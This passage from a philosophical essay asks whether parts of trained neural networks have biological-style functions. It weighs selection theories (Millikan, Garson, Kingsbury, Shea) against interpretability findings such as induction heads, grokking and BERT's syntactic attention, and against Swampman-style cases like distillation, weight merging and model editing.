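Even if single weights acquire functions in this way, the circuits they form may not. Kingsbury argues that a whole doesn't get a function just because its parts have them. If the handle, cog and blade of a can opener came together by accident, the result might open cans, but that would not be its function. The parts of a trained circuit, however, don't come together by accident. In a two-weight route, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight depends on the other weight, so training maintains both because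 of what they do jointly. This is a reason to say that the route persisted, and not just its weights.

### Winning tickets

A large network starts with a vast number of random connections, and some combinations of them are better starting points than others. In this respect, training does have existing variants to sort, contrary to the claim on which the objection was based.

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks to classify images, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained the reduced networks again. The reduced networks, often less than a fifth of the original size, learned about as well as the full ones. When the researchers gave the same connections new random values, the networks learned worse. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large network contains "winning tickets", smaller networks whose initial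 weights happen to suit training. In larger networks, the remaining weights generally had to be reset to their values from shortly after training began.

Researchers have also found parts of random networks that perform well without any change to their weights. In 2019 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found one that matched a trained network on a standard image-recognition test. They changed only which connections were switched on, so the finished network consists entirely of connections that existed at the start, with their original weights. However, their search used gradient descent to adjust a score for each connection, and kept the connections with the highest scores. The search can therefore be seen as instruction of the scores or as selection among the connections.

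Winning tickets weaken the objection but do not refute it. In ordinary training, the favoured weights still change a great deal, so their final form was not among the original variants. Nothing reproduces, either. Kingsbury discusses a close parallel in psychology, the proposal that infants are born with many possible concepts and experience fixes some and lets others disappear. She doubts that this is selection, because nothing in it reproduces. Garson can accept that a process of this kind gives things functions, provided that the candidates compete for something rather than merely survive or fail separately.

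### Being told and trying things out

Kingsbury thinks some learning may be selection, but much of it isn't. She adapts David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn's definition of selection as a repeated cycle of copying and variation in which the environment causes some variants to be copied more than others. She proposes that one thing is a copy of another only if they share properties, the earlier one causes the later one to exist, and some of the shared properties of the later one depend on those of the earlier one.

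Successive versions of a network pass all three tests. If training changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.6, the later version came from the earlier one, resembles it in most respects, and would have been different had the earlier one been different. Kingsbury warns that the tests are necessary but not sufficient. But even if each version is a descendant of the last, it is the last version's only direct descendant. On her view, gradient descent lacks a difference in how often rivals are copied, more than it lacks copying.

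Kingsbury's best candidate for learning by selection is a pigeon in a box. It scratches, turns and pecks until a peck on a button happens to produce food, and afterwards it pecks the button more often. A person who learns from a book that Paris is the capital of France need not have considered Madrid or Lyon, and the belief can form without any alternative being eliminated. Kingsbury therefore concludes that learning from testimony is not selection.

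Pre-training is more like learning from a book than learning by trial and error. Suppose a model gives the next token in a text a probability of 0.5, and gives two other tokens 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy loss pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 0.5, which is one minus its probability, and pushes the other scores down in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. The tokens compete for probability because the total is always one, but the text determines the right token in advance, so training can favour it even if the model has never produced it.

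Under Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation, whether gradient descent is a kind of selection might matter less than it seems. Shea defines a "task function" as an output that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilized. Natural selection can stabilize an output, and so can learning, if producing the output contributed to the system's disposition to produce it. In organisms, an output can also become stable by helping the organism persist.

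The learning condition is hard to apply to a network's first training steps. A network that answers 1 when the right answer is 3 has never produced 3, so producing 3 cannot have contributed to anything. But once its answers are about right, they cause almost no change to the weights, while wrong answers cause further changes, so right answers tend to last longer than wrong ones. That is enough for Shea's kind of stabilization, though the functions belong primarily to the network's outputs rather than its components.

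*Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* objects that Shea's conditions are too loose in one respect, because mere persistence sets no standard of success. A process sets such a standard only if it favours some outcomes over alternatives because of their consequences. Natural selection and learning from feedback do this, and so does gradient descent, at least for outputs, since the loss ranks each output against others the network might have given.

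### When outputs compete

Reinforcement learning is much more like training a pigeon in a Skinner box, because it rewards outputs the model itself produced. In one idealised case, the resemblance to natural selection is exact.

Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of outputs. Output i has a score z_i, and a rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all outputs j)

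Let f_i be the reward for output i, and let mean f be the average reward at the current probabilities. Policy-gradient methods change the scores in the direction that raises mean f. The ordinary gradient changes each score at the rate p_i(f_i − mean f). The "natural" gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. This removes the factor p_i:

dz_i/dt = f_i − mean f

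Under softmax, p_i changes at a rate equal to p_i times the difference between the rate of change of z_i and the average rate for all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. That average is zero here, because the rewards above the mean balance those below it. So

dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − mean f)

Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to describe how the share of each type changes in a large population whose types reproduce at different rates. If two outputs each have a probability of 0.5 and receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.8, the probability of the first grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a step of length one raises it to 0.6. This time the output has a rival, whose probability falls to 0.4.

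The ordinary gradient also raises the probability of the better of two outputs, but more slowly than natural selection would. With these rewards, that probability rises half as fast as the replicator equation predicts when the two outputs are equally likely, and about fifty times more slowly when the better output starts at 1%.

A real language model departs further from the ideal because all its answers depend on the same weights, so it has no separate score for each one. Training that favours one answer may also raise the probability of similar answers the model never tried, as if breeding from one zebra changed the coats of others in the herd.

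Some recent training methods explicitly compare rival outputs. In group-relative training, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model generates several answers to the same question, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct ones score half a point above the average, and training makes them more likely. If all four are correct, none scores above the average and the comparison has no effect, just as natural selection doesn't favor any variant when all do equally well.

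But it isn't obvious what these outputs pass on. Kingsbury considers the objection that one of the pigeon's pecks does not cause the next, because both come from the same state of its brain. She answers that hearts don't directly produce one another either, yet they still form lineages. Millikan counts repeated behaviours as copies. Garson prefers to say that one disposition has outlasted others, which avoids the question.

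Selection among outputs doesn't amount to selection among components. The scoring procedure compares whole answers, and gradient descent then calculates how each weight should change to make the better answers more likely. Garson's discussion of drug addiction has the same structure. A drug triggers dopamine release, which reinforces drug-taking over other behaviours. Garson argues that this is enough to give drug-taking a function, even if the changes in the synapses are pure construction. Likewise, a model's tendency to check its arithmetic may have been selected for getting answers right, while the attention heads behind it were never selected over other heads.

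### Choosing among whole models

Developers also select among finished networks. In a sweep, they train several networks with different learning rates, data mixtures or random starting weights, and keep the one that performs best. They also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release. Thousands of machines may run identical copies of a released model's weights, and the model may serve as the starting point for fine-tuned successors, until its developer retires it.

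All of this satisfies even a strict theory of selection, because there are variants that compete for computing power and users, and they are copied exactly. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers described in 2017, a whole cycle of selection takes place within one run. Many networks train side by side, and from time to time the weak performers copy the weights of stronger ones, along with slightly altered training settings. Unlike a single sweep, population-based training meets Kingsbury's requirement of repeated copying.

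Selection among whole models is too coarse to explain much about their parts. Choosing one network out of twenty provides at most about 4.3 bits of information, whereas a network contains millions or billions of weights. The winning network may have done better because of its circuit for matching brackets, but the choice also preserved thousands of other components. Selection *for* a component requires that networks with it did better than networks without it, because of what it did. Evolution can separate the effects of different components over many generations of inheritance and recombination, but a sweep over training runs has only one generation, and its candidates usually start from new random weights. A long series of fine-tuned models is closer to evolution because each model inherits components from the last, though gradient descent also changes those components.

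### Which theories give functions to what

The table shows what each process would give functions to.

| Account | Gradient descent alone | Competition under weight decay or limited room | Reinforcement learning over sampled outputs | Choice among whole models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proper function (Millikan) | Nothing | Nothing, since weights do not reproduce | Kinds of output, if repeating one is copying it | Models, and components that made the difference |
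| Derived proper function (Millikan) | Components | Components | Components and outputs | Nothing further |
| Differential retention (Garson) | Doubtful; components only affect each other's growth | Components that displaced rivals | Dispositions to produce outputs | Models, and components that made the difference |
| Repeated cycles of copying (Kingsbury) | Nothing | Nothing; this is sorting | Perhaps outputs, as with the pigeon | Models, if the cycle repeats |
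| Stabilization (Shea) | Outputs | Outputs | Outputs | Outputs, through design |
| Maintenance because of consequences (Godfrey-Smith in 1992) | Components | Components | Components and outputs | Models and components |

A component can have a derived proper function even if gradient descent is not selection. Developers copy training programs from one another and keep the ones that lower the loss, so a training program can have the proper function of lowering the loss. It does this by producing suitable components, which derive their functions from the program as the chameleon's new pattern derives its function from the mechanism in its skin. Kingsbury ends by pointing to this route as a remaining option for beliefs that no selection process produced.

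Garson complains that derived functions are hard to identify. Part of the human brain helps people recognise written words, a skill too recent for natural selection to have shaped. Its function might derive from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking any correlation in the surroundings, and he sees no obvious way to choose. In a network the producer is easier to identify, but its function, lowering the loss, is very general. Every useful component lowers the loss, so this function does not distinguish a component that matches quotation marks from one that counts brackets. A more specific function must come from how each component lowered the loss, and we can learn that only from its training history.

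## Finding out what a component was selected for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to separate two meanings of "selection". The toy is a closed tube divided into levels, and the holes in each level are smaller than those in the level above. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are all green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. Their colour plays no part in this, since a small red ball would also reach the bottom and a large green one would not. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober describes this as selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size.

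A finished network raises the same problem, because everything in it came through training, including parts and effects that made no difference to the loss. By the lenient standard for selection, a component has the selected-effect function F if

- its doing F lowered the loss during training, and
- this reduction explains why the component formed or why it persisted.

Garson's and Millikan's theories set further conditions, but they too depend on what the component did to the loss.

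Each condition needs its own experiment. To learn whether a component lowered the loss, researchers can keep it from forming and see how much worse the network performs. To learn why the component is there, they can change the training so that doing F helps less, and see whether the component still appears.

### What ablation leaves out

Interpretability researchers more often use ablation, in which they disable a component in a finished network and measure how much worse the network performs. Gao and colleagues did this with their quotation circuit. Ablation gives better evidence of a causal role than decoding, which shows only that some information can be read off a network's activations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a state can carry relevant information in a convenient form while nothing downstream uses it.

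What a component does in the finished network can differ from what it did during training. A component may be useful only early in training, while later parts adjust to its presence. Removing it would then disrupt the network even though it no longer contributes anything. Conversely, a component may matter only while the network is learning. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) describes simulated networks that include a special kind of unit, modelled on large spindle-shaped cells in the human brain. The units made learning more reliable, but 80% of the networks performed just as well when the units were removed after training, so ablating the finished networks would have suggested that the units did little.

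Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that researchers who examine only finished networks are prone to mistaken explanations of what they find. She compares them to Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest. Only the evolutionary history showed that the bird had been tricked. Similarly, a feature in a trained network may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, a side effect of training, or something needed only as a step towards something else. Saphra recommends repeating the analysis on checkpoints from earlier in the run, which takes little extra work.

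Saphra doesn't claim that training history is always necessary. Researchers can show that a unit responds to some property by studying only the finished network, much as people knew that eyes see long before Darwin. Watching a training run isn't enough to support causal claims, which need interventions. If a component appears just as the loss falls, it might have caused the fall, or the same changes in the weights might have produced both.

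### Dividing up the fall in the loss

One way to use the history is to divide each change in the loss among the weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, called their method loss change allocation. A weight's share of the change at one step is approximately

share = slope of the loss × change in the weight

Suppose one weight has a slope of −2 and rises by 0.01, while another has a slope of 1 and rises by 0.005. Their shares of the change in the loss are −0.02 and +0.005, so the first lowered the loss, the second raised it, and together they lowered it by about 0.015. A weight can move in a direction that raises the loss because each step uses only a small batch of examples, and because common training methods carry over some of the movement from earlier steps. Lan and colleagues measured slopes on the whole training set and refined the formula until the shares added up to the actual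 change in the loss, with a cumulative error below 1%.

They applied this to small networks that classify handwritten digits or photographs. On average over a training run, between 50% and 58% of the weights that had any effect helped at a given step. In one photograph classifier, a ResNet trained by ordinary gradient descent, the figure was 50.66%. Individual weights also helped only about half the time, so no small group of weights was responsible for all the improvement. A single step therefore provides almost no evidence about a weight's function.

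Over ten runs of the ResNet, changes to the first and last layers during training raised the loss on balance. When Lan and colleagues froze the first layer at its random starting values, it no longer raised the loss, but the other layers reduced the loss by less and the network did no better overall. Freezing the last layer did improve the training loss. A layer can therefore be indispensable to the network's output even though training that layer raised the loss.

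Loss change allocation also doesn't measure maintenance. A weight that stays constant because its usefulness offsets weight decay is allocated none of the change in loss. The method therefore helps explain how a component formed more than why it remained, which is what matters in modern-history theories.

A further difficulty is that the shares describe the average loss, while a component's function is usually more specific than lowering it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapted the method to single examples and to directions in weight space, which are combinations of changes to many weights. They grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

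The researchers first tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. To get some digits right, it must carry a 1 from the column to the right. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, the group with the most carrying contained only 51% of such cases. Using the shares of individual weights raised this to 79%, and using directions raised it to 97%. So the network learned carrying by changing along particular directions, which was not visible in the overall loss curve. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

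This is more informative than a record of which weights helped, because it indicates what they helped *with*. But it doesn't identify a component, since a direction of change may affect many circuits, and examples that improve together may depend on different mechanisms.

### Preventing a component from forming

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from it. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. One head attends from a verb to its object, for example, and another from a noun to its adjectives. This syntactic attention appears abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss, and soon afterwards the model begins to judge difficult grammatical constructions correctly.

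To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended to a word's grammatical neighbours. In other runs they rewarded such attention, or applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each kind.

| Training | Loss in predicting hidden words | Accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences |
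|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The rise in loss from 1.77 to 2.02 means the model typically gave the hidden word a probability about 22% lower. This is direct evidence that the attention pattern lowered the loss during training. Ablating a finished BERT could not provide such evidence.

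Rewarding the syntactic attention pattern, however, produced the worst loss of all. Suppressing it briefly improved the loss slightly, but the improvement was not significant in longer runs. The researchers think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which a model learns at about 6,000 steps if they suppress the attention. After long suppression, the model never acquired the attention pattern in the usual way, even when they removed the penalty.

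Sober's distinction matters here because grammatical neighbours are also good clues to a missing word. Saphra, who also worked on the BERT study, had noted that a model may process a phrase such as "football match" as a unit merely because the two words often occur together. The penalty discouraged attention to grammatical neighbours for any purpose, so training may have selected these heads for attending to informative words, which happen to be grammatical neighbours, as the small balls happened to be green. The drop in grammatical accuracy is some evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

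### Changing what pays

Research on induction heads comes closer to showing why a network has a particular component. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" occurred earlier in a text and "Mrs" occurs again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic observed that induction heads form at about the time language models become much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that the heads are largely responsible for this ability.

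*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced induction heads to particular training texts. It used an influence function, which estimates how a head's behaviour would change if training gave a piece of text slightly more weight, and applied it to the weights of individual heads in four small Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, program code and strings of gibberish. In the smallest model, texts that influenced one induction head tended to influence the others as well, but overlapped much less with those that influenced other kinds of head.

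They then retrained the models while preventing the most influential texts, at most a tenth of the total, from affecting the weights, and induction heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts made almost no difference. They also wrote programs to generate artificial texts with the same kinds of repetition, and adding these raised the heads' scores by about 10% to 16% by the end of the period studied. The artificial texts kept the repetition but varied the content, so this test is a good counterpart to repainting the balls. It suggests that training selects induction heads for exploiting repetition, whatever the text is about.

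The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed the influential texts or duplicated them. Heads even continued to develop when 95% of the texts in a stretch of training had no effect on the weights. These results are compatible with copying being the heads' function, because ordinary text is so repetitive that copying still helped with the remaining texts. But they mean the experiments mostly changed *when* the heads formed. A stricter test would remove the benefit of copying altogether.

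The link with in-context learning is harder to interpret. When Chen, Luo and Pan strengthened or weakened induction heads, the models' ability to use earlier text rose or fell too. They acknowledge that a hidden factor might affect both. Even if the heads cause the ability, their function might be only to continue repeated patterns, and some more general kinds of in-context learning might be by-products.

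The method has also been hard to apply to large models. Chen, Luo and Pan ranked the influential texts for two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain the models, because of the cost. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces how 200 fine-tuning examples influence when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refuses requests. It summarises the refusals as simple rules about the model's internal features, so it explains a pattern of behaviour rather than a particular component.

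### A general circuit replaces a memorised table

Some components disappear before training ends. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which wraps around to zero at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. The networks first memorised the sums they were trained on and failed on all others. Much later, they quite suddenly began to get the others right, which is known as grokking.

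Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The trained network treats numbers as angles, so that adding them becomes rotation around a circle. For inputs a and b and each possible answer c, it computes

cos(ω(a + b − c))

for several frequencies ω, each a multiple of 2π/113. Every one of these cosines is at its maximum when c is the right answer, and together they single it out.

Because the researchers knew the final circuit, they could measure it at earlier checkpoints. It had grown gradually while performance on new sums was still poor. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which acted as noise and obscured the general circuit's output. Performance improved suddenly during a clean-up phase, when training removed the memorising components.

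The memorised answers to the training sums were already good, and the network's answers to new sums could not affect its weights because those sums were not in the training data. So getting new sums right can't explain why the general circuit persisted. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that it persisted because it answers the training sums just as confidently with smaller weights, and weight decay in effect penalises large ones. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every further sum it stores, while the general circuit needs the same amount however many sums there are.

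This predicts that memorising should be more efficient than adding when there are few sums to learn. A network that had already learned to add should then go back to memorising if researchers continued its training on a small enough set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that experiments confirmed this "ungrokking". This is unusually strong evidence about why a circuit persists, because the experimenters changed which circuit was more efficient and the network switched to it.

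The test for functions must therefore count the penalty for large weights as part of what training reduces. Under this amended test, training selected the general circuit for answering the training sums with small weights. Success on new sums accompanied that property, much as being green accompanied being small. Whether the circuit's function is nevertheless to add *any* two numbers depends on how a theory treats properties that always occurred together in training.

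Measures of this kind are biased towards circuits that survive training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they can easily miss a circuit that was prominent for a while and left no trace. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical preprint, calls training "Darwinian selection" and equates a circuit's fitness with a gap between certain numbers that describe recent weight changes. Even if such gaps predict which circuits survive, this alone would not give the circuits functions, just as rocks on a beach don't have functions merely because their hardness predicts which ones survive.

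### When a strategy fades

In-context learning can also disappear. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers trained on tasks that they could solve using either examples in the context or information stored in their weights. The models first learned to use the examples, then stopped using them while the training loss was still falling.

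Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found out what happened inside a smaller model, with two layers of eight attention heads. Each training sequence showed the model two handwritten characters with their labels, then another drawing of one of them to label. The model could copy the label from the matching example or, because each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training, remember it.

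To see which strategy the model was using, the researchers swapped the labels of the two examples. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, so it was relying on the examples. Later it gave the label that the character had always had. It had learned to use memory to choose between the labels in the sequence, since it did little better than chance when the character's usual label was missing. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences.

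The changeover took place almost entirely in the first layer. Its heads first attended to the previous token, as an induction circuit requires, and later to the current position. The second-layer heads continued to find a label and copy it to the output. Replacing the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training changed the model's behavior little, except in checkpoints from the very start of the run.

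The second-layer heads resemble Darwin's example of baring the teeth, where the form stayed the same and the function changed. They copied labels first for in-context learning and later for a slower strategy that relied on memory. Further experiments complicate this comparison. A model trained on sequences that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the original run, which by then served the memory strategy. The memory strategy had apparently helped build the parts that in-context learning used. The heads may therefore have served both strategies for a time and then lost one use, rather than switching from one function to another.

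The researchers also made matching easier by using the very same drawing for the matching example and the third character, and in-context learning then did not fade. In-context learning also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model. So the strategy was useful in both cases, but whether it persisted depended on how well it worked compared with its rival.

### Leftovers and side effects

By-products are common, but showing that a component is one takes some care. The simplest cases are weights with no effects at all. In one of Lan and colleagues' digit classifiers, about 20% of the weights had no effect on the loss, mostly because they were connected to pixels that are blank in every image. Those weights persisted only because the researchers didn't use weight decay, which would have shrunk them toward zero.

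A useful component can have side effects. In the Wikipedia model, Kangaslahti and colleagues found a direction of change in the weights that lowered the loss on phrases in apposition, such as "Paris, the capital", and raised it on similar-looking phrases such as list items. The reductions were generally larger than the increases. If training moved the weights that way because of the reductions, the harm to lists is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes.

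A vestigial component must have once lowered the loss, have stopped doing so, and still be there. The memorising weights in the addition network fail the last condition because training removed them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) offers better candidates. It finds that after Pythia models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects, fewer and fewer units at the subject account for the same degree of control over the verb. The number of units levels off around halfway through training, while performance stays constant. In two runs where the loss had jumped suddenly, the number rose instead.

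Under a modern-history theory, the units that dropped out have lost the function of helping with agreement. They are vestigial only if they still encode the subject's grammatical number without this serving any purpose. They may instead do something else now, and the result doesn't show which is the case. Such changes may be common. *Training, learning and inference* (Wang 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that the main component behind a capability often changed during the training of small language models.

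| Component | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Functional: continuing repeated patterns | Fairly firm in small models; the wider role in in-context learning is less certain |
| Syntactic attention in BERT | Functional: improving predictions | Firm that it lowered the loss; uncertain that training selected it for tracking grammar |
| General circuit for modular addition | Functional: answering the training sums economically | Firm, but for one artificial task |
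| Memorising weights in the same network | Functional at first, then removed | Firm |
| First-layer heads in the labelling model | Repurposed, with a change in what they do | Firm for the small model |
| Second-layer heads in the labelling model | Repurposed, or shared and then kept for one use | Firm that both strategies used them; the order is uncertain |
| Weights connected to blank pixels | Leftover, with no function | Firm |
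| Worse predictions for lists in the Wikipedia model | By-product of a useful change | Tentative |
| Units that drop out of agreement circuits | Possibly vestigial | Weak |

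## Networks with the same weights but different histories

The single-weight network described earlier must turn an input of 2 into an output of 3. Training brings the weight to 1.5. Somebody could also type 1.5 into a file, or a random-number generator could produce it. All three files would be identical, but on a selected-effect theory the weight may have a function in the trained network and none in the random one.

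Philosophers know this problem from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson's body as he stands nearby and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, "Swampman", moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. He can't recognise Davidson's friends, for example, because he has never met them.

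Davidson was concerned with what Swampman had never learned. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, and she denied it beliefs and hopes because it had no evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she extends this conclusion to Swampman's body. She argues that his organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. Her example is a cannibal, for whom making good soup is as much the function of Swampman's brain as thinking is.

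Many people find this absurd. Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came together by accident, and claimed that their parts would still have functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander replied that in nature anything so intricately organised has a history of selection, so we habitually infer functions from organisation, and this habit misleads us about the imaginary rabbits. Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is.

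### Imaginary creatures and real kinds

Millikan's main defence is that a scientific category need not fit our intuitions about imaginary cases. She calls a group a "real kind" if what we learn from some members holds for most others, and holds for a reason. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copied genes and selection removes harmful mutations. No such process connects Swampman to humans. We can infer that he salivates, but only because the story makes him a double of Davidson, who does. Human psychology therefore doesn't cover him, so his case can't refute a theory of what human beliefs are. Neander defended the theory in a similar way.

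Papineau once held that a good theory should override the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Then a student asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them, since they had no thoughts. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he gives a different answer. He compares beliefs to water, which is H2O even though some other liquid could have filled the rivers and quenched our thirst. Similarly, states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs in the actual world, even if other states could play it elsewhere. We would gladly drink the other liquid in a desert, and what we care about morally is likewise the role. This defence requires Swampman to be imaginary. Papineau says that actual cases would be "a real threat", and that the theory would be false if there were plenty of them. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman,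 and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious fails anyway, and tries to restate the objection without him.

In networks, such cases can be real. For example, a unit might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiply each by a weight, add a third number and output 1 if the total is above zero. If someone draws all three numbers at random between −1 and 1, one unit in 48, on average, will output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Like Swampman, such a unit arises by chance, so the fact that it computes "and" doesn't explain why it exists.

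According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but thinks they can gain it as he learns from feedback and his successful behaviour stabilises. A network with fixed weights can't learn in this way, so its states could gain content only if it were trained further or if people kept using it because it worked.

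### Six ways to make a network

Most networks with unusual histories are not pure accidents. Papineau discusses a silicon implant that replaces part of a brain. If technicians designed the implant, it has a kind of selection history, through their beliefs and desires, but a duplicate that formed overnight from stray molecules has none. The table applies three theories to the components of networks that people made in different ways.

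| How the network was made | Millikan | Differential retention | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a file bit for bit | Functions of the original components | The same, if functions belong to patterns of weights and not to pieces of memory | Same as in the original |
| Distillation: training one network to imitate another's outputs | Derived functions, from the new training run | Only for components that displaced rivals in the new run | Depends on the new network's wiring |
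| Merging: averaging the weights of two networks | Inherited where both parents have the same component | Inherited in the same cases | Whatever the merged component contributes |
| Editing: calculating new weights to change one fact | Derived function, from the editing program | None for the new fact | Producing the new answer |
| Compiling: translating a written program into weights | Derived functions, from the compiler and the programmer | None | Carrying out a step of the program |
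| Random weights that happen to work | None | None, until something keeps them because they work | Whatever the component contributes |

Cummins's account ignores history, so it always gives identical files in identical systems the same functions. The other two accounts need more explanation.

A copied file easily meets Millikan's condition that a change in the original would have changed the copy. If a component of the copy lacked a function because the competition with its rivals took place in another computer's memory, hardly any component in use would have one, since large training runs constantly move weights between chips, and developers save the results to disk and run copies of them. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask a related question about reference. If someone trains a network on duck photographs in Oslo and emails it to Austin, are the states of the Austin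 copy also about ducks? They suspect that many questions like this have no settled answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to talk about such systems.

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each answer. The student's answers are copies of the teacher's in Millikan's sense, because different answers from the teacher would have produced a different student. But its components are not copies, since rearranging the teacher's inner parts without changing its outputs would have produced exactly the same student.

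The difference affects what counts as an error. Suppose the teacher mistakes huskies for wolves and the student does the same. The student's components are doing what lowered its loss, which was agreeing with the teacher, so by that standard its answer succeeds. But if the student's answers also inherit the function of the teacher's answers, which was to name the right animal, then calling a husky a wolf is an error even when the teacher does it too.

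Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2022 that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model often gives better results than any single version. The versions share most of their internal structure because they come from the same model, so a component they have in common survives averaging much as it would survive copying. Where two versions have different weights, the averaged weight matches neither, as when 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.5. A child, by contrast, inherits whole genes from each parent.

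Averaging can destroy a route that works in both parent networks. For example, a route might consist of two weights in a row, both equal to 1 in one parent and both equal to −1 in the other. Both versions pass a signal through unchanged, since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. But both averaged weights are 0, so the merged route passes no signal. On Cummins's account, it therefore doesn't have the function of carrying the signal. Millikan could call it a malformed descendant that has the function but fails to perform it, as she does with some malformed hearts, but only if merging is close enough to normal copying. That is hard to argue here, because the merged route has neither parent's weights nor their effect.

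Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues showed in 2022 how to edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used gradient descent to find the signal that one layer should produce when the tower is mentioned, but calculated the change to the layer's weights directly with a formula. In a simplified example, a subject produces the signals 2 and 1, which a layer multiplies by the weights 0.5 and 1 to give a total of 2, and the editor wants 4. To find the smallest sufficient change, the editor divides the missing 2 by 2² + 1² = 5 and adds 0.4 times each signal to its weight. The new weights are 1.3 and 1.4, and the total is 2.6 + 1.4 = 4. Meng and colleagues' formula also limits how much the edit disturbs other facts.

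The new association never lowered the loss on any text, so differential retention gives it no function. On Millikan's theory, the editing program can give it one, which is to produce a false answer. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar change on a larger scale. In their example, a network is trained to recognise Pacific black ducks, and a program then reweights it to recognise eiders, using a description of them instead of retraining. If the reweighted network responds to a black duck, it does what training selected its weights for but fails to do what the reweighting was for.

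In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without a loss function or training data. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, using an attention head that averages over the preceding tokens. This average should shrink as other letters arrive, whereas a shrinking average caused errors in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit.

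The compiled head has the clearest purpose of any component in the table because somebody wrote that purpose down, but it has no function under a theory that requires retention. Defenders can restrict such a theory to parts that nobody designed, as Garson does by leaving artifacts aside.

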